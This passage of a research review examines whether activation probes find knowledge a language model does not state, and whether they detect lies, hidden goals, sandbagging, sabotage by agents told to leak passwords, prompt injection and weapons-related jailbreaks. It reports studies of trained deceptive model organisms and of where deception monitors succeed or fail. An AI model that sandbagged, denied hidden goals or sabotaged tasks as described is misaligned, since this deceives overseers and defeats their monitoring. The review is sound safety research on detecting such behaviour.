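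The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model judge which answers were right. The probe had the highest K for all four kinds of question in all three models. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

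One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The table shows Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

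P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly, so by this definition the model knows the answer perfectly. But the probe gives every answer a probability below 50%, including only 8% for "Volvo", which is correct. Someone who used the probe to check answers one at a time would reject them all. K measures only whether the scores are in the right order, and we usually mean more than that when we say that someone knows a fact.

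For 9% of questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct, but when the researchers added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones. The probe can't have done this just by tracking how likely the model was to generate each answer, because the correct answers were extremely unlikely.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about statistics for regions and companies. It fits a linear model to activations using a few dozen labelled examples, and finds that the linear model often estimates a statistic better than the language model's written answer does, especially when the statistic is uncommon. This is weaker evidence that the language model knew the statistic, because the linear model could have estimated it from other encoded facts, such as a region's wealth and main industries.

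### Reading the output properly

How researchers score a model's answers can affect whether a probe beats the model's output, even on multiple-choice questions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual methods. In cloze scoring, researchers append each option to the question separately and measure the probability the model gives it, so the prompt never includes the other options. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, marked A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability.

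In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, and chose the option whose activation lay furthest along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this beat cloze scoring, in which the model sees one option at a time, by 9.7 to 32 percentage points across five models. They took such results as a sign that the models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs use. But a model that does poorly under cloze scoring may do much better when it can compare the options, so the direction's lead may reflect the weakness of the scoring method.

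TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, so a model may repeat a myth in its answers while representing the truth. Armstrong and colleagues gained 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA with a direction fitted to its own questions, but at most 13 points with the direction from the science questions. If both directions tracked what the model takes to be true, we would expect them to transfer better. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the TruthfulQA direction separates cautious answers from overconfident ones, which a probe could partly do from an answer's wording. A classifier trained on the text of the same answers would show how much the wording explains.

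In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where a model's knowledge is lost. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training, so the model appeared to have far more knowledge than its answers showed.

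Most of this information was also in the output. The researchers subtracted the score (logit) that the model gave to "NO" from the score it gave to "YES". This margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. It tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for both, so the model always chose "YES". Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters.

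The probe kept a larger advantage over the margin on another task, in which the small model had to judge whether an ant ended up at a stated position after a series of moves. On short paths, the probe's AUROC was about 0.70 and the margin's was 0.59. On long paths, both were close to chance, which suggests that the model did not represent the answer.

Other studies also find small advantages over a good reading of the output:

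- For Mishra and colleagues' medical questions, the linear probe beat the model's own yes-or-no probability by 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC in the two smaller models and by 0.01 or less in the two larger ones.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already combined several output signals. The AUROC rose by 0.002 and 0.004 on questions about whether an identifier exists, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions.
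- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over features of the prompt, such as the question's category.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in whether they take what a model "says" to be the text it writes, the probability of that text, or its verdict on a proposed answer. The gap between probe and output is largest for the text, smaller for its probability, and smallest for the verdict. The same pattern appears within Gekhman and colleagues' results, where P(True) was the best external method in every case and accounts for Llama's small gap. Models clearly know things they don't write in their answers, but most of this supposedly hidden knowledge can be recovered from their output probabilities.

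Poor thresholds do not explain the rest of Gekhman and colleagues' result. K compares answers only with other answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score does not change K. Villuri and colleagues' correction would therefore not close the gap between the probe and P(True).

The difference in tasks may explain more of it. In a multiple-choice or logic question, the prompt gives the model the options or premises, and the model can work out an answer from them. Questions about obscure record labels test recall, and a model may store a fact so weakly that it barely affects its verdict. The number of candidates also matters, because ranking hundreds of plausible answers requires finer distinctions than choosing among four.

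The probe is also trained on labelled examples, while P(True) is not. A fairer test would use the same labels to train a classifier on the output probabilities alone. A classifier trained on the text of the questions and answers would be a useful second baseline. Villuri and colleagues found that, when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. Gekhman and colleagues rank answers to the same question, so cues about which questions are hard can't help the probe, but it could still learn what a plausible author's name looks like.

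None of this evidence for unstated knowledge required a nonlinear probe. Gekhman and colleagues expect that better internal methods than theirs exist, and an MLP might well find a larger gap. Their definition would count the whole increase as hidden knowledge, because it doesn't limit how much computation an internal method can use. For example, an MLP could rank the right record label first by matching the singer's genre to the label's, and K would rise even if the model had never connected the singer with the label. Editing the singer's genre in the activations, as was done with the recalled city in the Canberra example, would help check for this.

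## Can an expressive probe show that a model is lying?

A model lies when it states something that it believes to be false. Let s be +1 if the model affirms a claim and −1 if it denies it, and let b be +1 if the model believes the claim and −1 if it believes the opposite. The statement is a lie when

s·b = −1

Lying therefore has the same form as the toy example. If a network represents s and b along separate directions and never compares them, a linear probe can't detect its lies, but an MLP probe can.

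Whether such an MLP probe shows that the model lied depends on the definition of lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Under this definition, the probe can compare s with b itself, as long as b is what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds the condition that the model must be aware, at the moment it makes the statement, that the statement is a lie, because detectors are meant to pick up a signal of lying itself. An MLP probe that did the comparison itself wouldn't show that the model knew it was lying. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

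Both definitions require evidence of a belief. Philosophers' standards for belief are demanding, and Hollinsworth and colleagues use three practical ones instead, any of which is enough:

- The context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool.
- The model affirms the claim when researchers remove the pressure that made it say the opposite.
- The model did well in training that it could have done well in only by learning the claim.

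Role-play makes it harder to say what a model believes. Suppose a model playing a conspiracy theorist says the Moon landing took place on a film set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model might sincerely adopt the belief while playing the role, in which case it isn't lying. Whether a probe looks accurate could therefore depend on which definition of lying is used.

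### A linear probe trained on instructions to deceive

Newer detectors are usually compared with a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They gave a model true statements of fact, each once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to be dishonest, and trained logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then tested the probe in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

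They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When the threshold was set using the scores of whole responses, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

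The training labels raise a deeper problem. The statements were true after both instructions, so the labels recorded which instruction the model had received and not whether it had lied. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often the two agree. Suppose that the model lies at rate d_h when told to be honest and at rate d_d when told to deceive. If both instructions are equally common, the instruction matches the model's behaviour in a share

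½·[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. For example, if a model never lies when told to be honest and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, the labels match its behaviour 80% of the time. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that gave no answer at all, true or false. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received, so a high score on this task isn't enough to show that a probe detects lies.

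A probe may also detect lies a model was told to tell but miss those it tells spontaneously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds by measuring how often a detector scores a deceptive response above a truthful response to the same prompt. This happened 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies and 53% to 72% of the time for spontaneous ones, where 50% is chance. At the threshold the researchers had chosen for use, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% of those from one with 70 billion. According to the paper, this isn't strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

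### Lies that researchers trained into a model

Cooney and colleagues built a harder test from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a hidden trait in order to test ways of detecting it. They trained 13, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, on two versions of the language model Qwen. One kind treats the user as female. It uses feminine forms for the speaker when translating a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another, the maths sandbagger, deliberately gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and denies doing so.

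To check that the models held these beliefs, the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike their training. Models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time in the older version of Qwen and 78% in the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming.

The table compares three detectors on these models and on lies that prompts led other models to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it correctly labels honest, so chance is 0.5. The figures are medians.

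| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers designed the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions detector uses only the output probabilities of the model's answers to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

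Part of the fall comes from badly placed thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest replies, even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had set the threshold on ordinary conversations, and it didn't suit the new models.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training it into the model, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training seems to explain its drop. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe stayed at chance, which suggests it can't detect this kind of secret, whether prompted or trained. The search for each probe's best design included two-layer MLPs, so the option of a nonlinear probe didn't prevent the drop, though the researchers chose among the designs using prompted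 lies.

### Why it is hard to verify a lie

To score a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believes, but finding out what a model believes when it says the opposite is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, and the lies that matter most may be the ones no method can detect. The circularity also favours some detectors. A language model that judged the trained models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies.

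Tests that skip this step may contain no lie to detect, because a model can learn to deny something by reflex without believing that the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of these used Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without such training. When the researchers asked it about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it confessed to each one on 17.5% to 20% of the questions.

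Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among many for auditing a model. A detector could do this with only a moderate signal, even if it picked up something related to lying, such as general misbehaviour, instead of lying itself. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current methods are far from meeting the strong hope but could plausibly meet the weak one, and suggest that probes that read more than one layer might do better.

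### Four probes trained on more varied lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether more data and more powerful probes would help. They assembled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In each transcript, the context alone is enough to determine whether the assistant's last statement is false, so the researchers can reuse the labels for any competent model without investigating its beliefs. They call these falsehoods contextual, to distinguish them from introspective falsehoods, which can't be identified from the context alone, such as a model's denial of a goal it acquired in training.

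About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the assistant's first answer and its reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive. For this question, "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and "No" is a lie after an honest one. A probe therefore can't tell whether the reply is a lie from either one alone, and has to use the relation between them.

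The researchers trained four kinds of probe, all of which read the same six layers. For the largest Qwen model, the table gives each probe's size and its AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts. It also gives each probe's median AUROC on eight smaller models with hidden goals.

| Probe | What it reads | Adjustable weights | Held-out FIBS | Hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, each layer separately | 24,582 | 0.925 | 0.90 |
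| MLP ensemble | One token, each layer separately | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.89 |
| Covariance | Many tokens, six layers together | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Axial | Many tokens, six layers together | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.91 |

The two ensembles average the scores of six probes, one for each layer. Their held-out figures in the table are averages for the six separate probes, not scores for the ensemble. The covariance probe uses the average activation across tokens and measures which features vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

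Only the comparison between the two ensembles isolates the effect of nonlinearity, because they read the same activations. The MLP's advantage was 0.031 on held-out FIBS transcripts, and it had none on hidden goals. The covariance and axial probes are also nonlinear, but they read more tokens and combine layers, so their higher scores are not evidence that the model stores lies nonlinearly. To tell whether nonlinearity or the extra input raised those scores, researchers would need a linear probe that reads the same tokens and layers together, and none of the four is such a probe.

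If the four combinations of honest and deceptive answers are about equally common, a linear probe that could read only the two answers separately would score at chance. The linear probes scored 0.925 on the whole dataset, which suggests that the network has usually combined the answers by the layers the probes read. Some of this combining may be accidental, since even random nonlinear units can make a comparison of the two answers linearly decodable.

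Hollinsworth and colleagues justify more expressive probes partly by citing *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), which trained linear probes to recognise arguments that models had written for wrong answers. The study repeatedly deleted the direction a probe used and trained another probe, finding between 20 and nearly 100 such directions depending on the model. This shows that the information is redundant or spread out, but a single linear probe can add up many directions at once, so it isn't evidence that detecting deception takes a nonlinear probe.

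### The same denial from two models

To test introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and trained one of their own. The model they trained steers enterprise customers who ask about graphics chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies having this goal.

In one test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it both denied having the goal, so only the first was lying. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts distinguished the lies from the honest denials. The axial probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Differences in the text therefore can't explain this result, though they are a possible explanation for many other results for truth and lie probes, which undermines those results.

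But the two models also have different weights, so a probe might detect which model it is reading instead of the lie. Two further comparisons make this less likely. One compares, within each of the eight models, denials of the model's own goal with denials of goals it didn't have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the maths sandbagger.

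The other comparison changed only the customer type in the Bird Labs model's prompt. The researchers had trained the model to have the goal with enterprise customers and to behave normally with free ones. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, with an AUROC of 0.997 against its honest answers. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers, where the AUROC was 0.745. The model's training had included questions about the goal from both types of customer, so a probe that responded only to familiar questions should have flagged both sets of denials. But the AUROC of 0.745 suggests that some of the probe's signal comes from the topic, or that the model partly keeps the goal with free customers.

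The probe may still be detecting an active goal rather than a false denial of one. Every reply in these comparisons was a denial, so s never changed and the lies differed from the honest replies only in b. A linear probe can decode b by itself, which may be why the MLP had no advantage here. The Bird Labs model reveals its goal when a user gives it a password, so researchers could compare the probe's scores when the model denies the goal and when it admits it. The score should drop with the admission if the probe detects lies, but not if it detects the goal.

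Two other tests of introspective falsehoods are harder to interpret. One used questions on politically sensitive topics about which models from China often make false statements. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, another language model labelled the answers from their text, so a probe might also detect the typical wording of false answers.

The other test used multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer, and probed whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial and covariance probes consistently beat both ensembles. With thresholds set in advance, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies in most of the larger models, while neither ensemble caught more than 42% in any model when the written reasoning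 was removed. The more powerful probes' advantage could come from reading more tokens and layers.

### Asking the model works about as well

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with a much simpler method, which was to append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measure how much more probability the model gave to "No" than to "Yes". Across the eight models with hidden goals, this self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. For the models with a belief about the user's gender, the self-report scored 0.96 and 0.97, much better than the probe. So, as with unstated facts, most of the information the probe found in the activations was also in the model's output probabilities.

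Both methods fall far short of the strong hope. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the self-report caught 39%.

Both methods, and another language model trained to interpret activations, did worst on the maths sandbagger. The probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 5% of the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the sandbagger may not believe it has the goal when the conversation contains no maths. In its written reasoning, it tends to write that it was trained to underperform rather than that it does underperform. When they added a maths question and the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

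Their explanation is plausible, but it shows how easily researchers can change their view of what a model believes when a detector fails. Before the probe missed these denials, they had accepted the written reasoning as sufficient evidence to label them lies. The added question also changes the test, because the conversation now contains evidence of the hidden behaviour. The probe might compare the denial with the wrong answer a few lines earlier, making the case closer to the contextual falsehoods it was trained on.

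### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues found that probes did poorly on these models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found that they did well. In a direct comparison on the seven shared kinds of model, the Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. The axial probe scored higher on six kinds, which were grouped into two sets, and about 0.04 lower on the maths sandbagger.

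The studies differ in almost every part of the method. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on a model's statements about which country a city is in, while the axial probe was trained on the much more varied FIBS transcripts. The questions and honest replies also differed. To estimate how much probe design mattered, Hollinsworth and colleagues used FIBS to train linear probes that each read one layer and one token. Their median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Probe design therefore explains about half of the 0.19 gap if we use the best layer, and all of it if we use the worst.

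This doesn't show that the network stores lies nonlinearly, because the axial probe also reads more of the network. The axial probe's advantage almost disappears in the test described earlier, where the researchers removed the written reasoning and appended a question about truthfulness. There the linear ensemble had a median of 0.90 and the axial probe had 0.91. This may be because the question prompts the model to compare its denial with what it knows, so a simple probe can read the result from one token. Without the question, the probe may have to gather the information from several tokens and make the comparison itself.

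### Detecting sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the probes to monitor AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. In each episode the agent had an ordinary task, and in some it also had secret instructions to do a harmful side task, such as leaking passwords. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

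The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, and 0.980 on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The strongest language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, with the largest Qwen model as the agent, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than one such monitor did. The researchers set these thresholds on the same episodes they used for testing, so detection might be worse in real use.

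The comparison also gives the probes an advantage. The agent's activations depend on its secret instructions, which the language-model monitors didn't see. But detecting those instructions isn't enough to explain the probes' scores. For the largest Qwen model on SHADE-Arena, 11,021 of the 16,896 harmless steps came from episodes without a side task, and the rest came from before the sabotage began. A probe that detected only the instructions would score all the steps from the first group below the sabotage steps and tie on the rest. Its AUROC would be

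(11,021 + ½·5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83

The probes did much better than this, so they must also have detected that the agent had begun the side task.

On SHADE-Arena, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other on the larger models, except on Kimi K3, where the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, the MLP ensemble 0.94, and the other two 0.98. The MLP's lead over the linear ensemble on Kimi K3 depends heavily on the amount of training data. When the researchers increased the training set from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, the MLP's AUROC rose by 0.175 and the linear ensemble's by 0.007. With the smaller training set, the MLP would probably have done worse than the linear ensemble.

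Good results on this test show that the agent's activations differ when a denial would be false, which may be enough for monitoring. They don't show that the agent lied, because the researchers wrote both replies to the question themselves, and the agent might have confessed if they had let it answer.

### Better training data can matter more than a better probe

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested directly whether nonlinearity helps a probe detect unfamiliar lies. They trained several probes, including a quadratic one, on 1,000 examples of honest and dishonest chat responses from the DolusChat dataset, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows average AUROC.

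| Model | Logistic regression | Quadratic probe | Linear probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The quadratic probe did better on Gemma and worse on the other model. Nearly all of its advantage on Gemma came from one test, in which models denied knowing how to do something dangerous, and there the score rose from well below chance only to about chance. The probes in the last column were trained on labelled examples from the test they would face, and they read the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception. They may have learned shortcuts specific to each test, but their scores show that a linear probe can separate these responses with the right examples. The main difficulty was transfer to new kinds of lie, and the quadratic probe didn't solve it.

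Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Two of the four tests pressure models to hide dangerous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels for one of these tests on a different model, and their automated reviewer disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies.

Von Klinski and colleagues show how much the choice of training data can affect a linear probe. They tested eight existing linear probes on pairs of answers in which the false answer followed the user's instructions and the true one didn't. For example, the user might ask for an answer in square brackets, and the model would give the right number in round brackets or the wrong number in square ones. Seven probes scored below chance at picking out the true answer. The eighth scored above chance, but on another test it ranked every pair the wrong way round.

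The researchers then trained a new linear probe on data similar to an earlier probe's, but including questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. The AUROC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the bracket test, and from 0.885 to 0.976 on statements by models playing conspiracy theorists and similar characters. The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers had designed the training data with these confusions in mind, and they expect that other confusions remain. Still, the improvement did not require a probe with more capacity.

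### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu explains precisely how such confusions arise. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. Let t be the true bit, coded as +1 or −1, let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, and let p be the answer that the rules prescribe. Then

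p = t·r

Suppose that a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. There r is always +1, so p and t are identical. The labels can't determine whether the probe has learned to decode the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, p is always the opposite of t, so the same probe's two AUROCs must satisfy

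AUROC for t + AUROC for p = 1

A score far below 0.5 for truth is therefore the same result as a score far above 0.5 for the prescribed answer. It doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

This happened with a version of the language model Gemma that had learned through rewards to give rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, linear probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals. Linear probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still linearly decodable. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

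A nonlinear probe trained only on allies would face the same ambiguity. Training it on rivals as well creates a different problem. Because r is always +1 or −1,

t = p·r

so the truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role. Jayabahu notes that a linear probe can't decode the truth from those two facts alone. It follows that a nonlinear probe could. All the probes that Jayabahu reports are linear, so this is an inference and not a result of the study. Even if a network no longer represented the true bit separately, an MLP probe could multiply the answer the network was about to give by the role of the listener, and recover the truth perfectly. A researcher might then conclude that the model "still knows" the truth while it lies, when the activation holds only its answer and its listener.

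The linear probe's success is better evidence here, but it doesn't show that the model has a belief either. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In one Gemma model, probes trained on both roles could decode this bit only after layer 16, which suggests they weren't just reading the prompt. But Jayabahu did not manage to train a model that reliably lied to rivals in this version.

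Jayabahu also tested whether the reward-trained Gemma model used the direction that the successful probe had found. The probe decoded the truth perfectly, but pushing activations along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

An edit like the one in the Canberra example could show whether an MLP probe reads the truth or reconstructs it. If researchers changed the listener's role in the activation from rival to ally, a probe that multiplies the prescribed answer by the role would flip its prediction of the secret bit, even though the bit had not changed.

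## Does a deception monitor need the model to know what the probe detects?

A monitor raises an alarm when a model in use seems to be misbehaving. Its operators need the alarms to predict misbehaviour, but they don't need a theory of what the model knows. If an MLP probe detects lies by comparing a model's answers with its beliefs, it doesn't matter to them that the probe, rather than the model, made the comparison. On this practical view, any signal is good enough if it keeps predicting misbehaviour in use.

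The signal doesn't even have to come from the model that produced the behaviour. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They trained linear probes to detect whether the latest material an agent had received contained such instructions. One probe, trained on the activations of the small model Qwen3-8B, did about as well on transcripts from other models as probes trained on those models' own activations. Because it used only Qwen3-8B's activations, it can't have been detecting what the other models knew. Planted instructions appear in the transcript, so any capable model can find them there, but it has no such access to a hidden goal that only another model acquired in training.

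The objection to the practical view is that a probe may rely on things that merely accompany deception. For example, a probe that detects instructions to deceive will miss spontaneous lies. If the probe instead detects something the model has to use to deceive, the signal should be present whenever the model deceives.

The objection holds for accidental cues, but a signal that the probe computes itself need not be accidental. A probe that compares a model's answer with its belief would keep working as long as the model kept encoding both the same way, even if the model never compared them. A model can also rely on an accidental cue, such as an instruction to deceive that it follows.

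A direct test would start with many probes that score equally well on familiar data. Researchers would edit the signal each probe detects and measure how much the model's deceptive behaviour changes. They would then test the probes on new topics, attacks and prompt lengths. If the probes whose signals the model relies on did best, that would favour the objection. If reliance didn't predict transfer and the probes still worked, that would favour the practical view.

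### Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear monitor usually scores every token and averages the scores. An attention probe learns which tokens to count most:

score = α₁(v·y₁) + … + α_n(v·y_n), where α_j = exp(q·y_j) / [exp(q·y₁) + … + exp(q·y_n)]

Here y_j is the activation at token j, v scores each token, and q sets its weight. The probe is nonlinear because the weights depend on the activations. The weighting lets a few relevant tokens outweigh many irrelevant ones.

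Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained such probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes passed each activation through a small MLP before computing attention. The researchers trained them on short prompts, then ran them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of which were harmless code.

To see why length is a problem, suppose that 200 harmful tokens score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and attention gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of any other token.

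| Way of combining scores | 2,000-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.4 | −0.6 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

Taking the maximum solves this problem, but longer prompts then give ordinary tokens more chances to score high by accident. One maximum-based probe flagged 8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with more heads flagged 82%. Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest.

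The table compares four of their probes. The last column combines results on nine test sets. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
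| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Both linear probes learn their weights the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores. That difference alone cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, so a linear probe could already recognise the harmful tokens. The nonlinear designs helped mainly by avoiding the false alarms that came with this fix. The comparison doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the MLP and how much from attention.

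The linear probes may also have done worse because they were poorly trained. On a separate set of public classification tasks, with training and testing under the same conditions, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for an earlier study's logistic regression and only 0.814 for the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained themselves. They attribute the shortfall to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. On TruthfulQA, the task closest to lie detection, the attention probe beat logistic regression by only 0.94 to 0.93.

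### A linear probe in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor designed to detect attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's Claude models. Its probe is linear but reads every layer of the model at once.

The probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and weighting the loss at each position t by

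exp(z_t) / [sum of exp(z) over all positions]

where z_t is the averaged score. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can call the opening harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a heavy weight.

Both changes lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and so did reading more layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded, nearly matching the rate for a classifier that Cunningham and colleagues had fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They achieved this by reading more layers and using a better loss, without a nonlinear probe.

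### Gains from nonlinearity alone

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, isolated the effect of nonlinearity by giving linear and nonlinear probes the same activations. Their nonlinear probes included truncated polynomial classifiers, which add terms of increasing degree to a linear probe. For an activation z, averaged over the prompt's tokens, the score is

P(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σ_r λ_r(u_r·z)² + Σ_r λ′_r(u′_r·z)³ + …

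One squared term is enough for the toy example, because (a + b)² is 4 when the facts agree and 0 when they differ.

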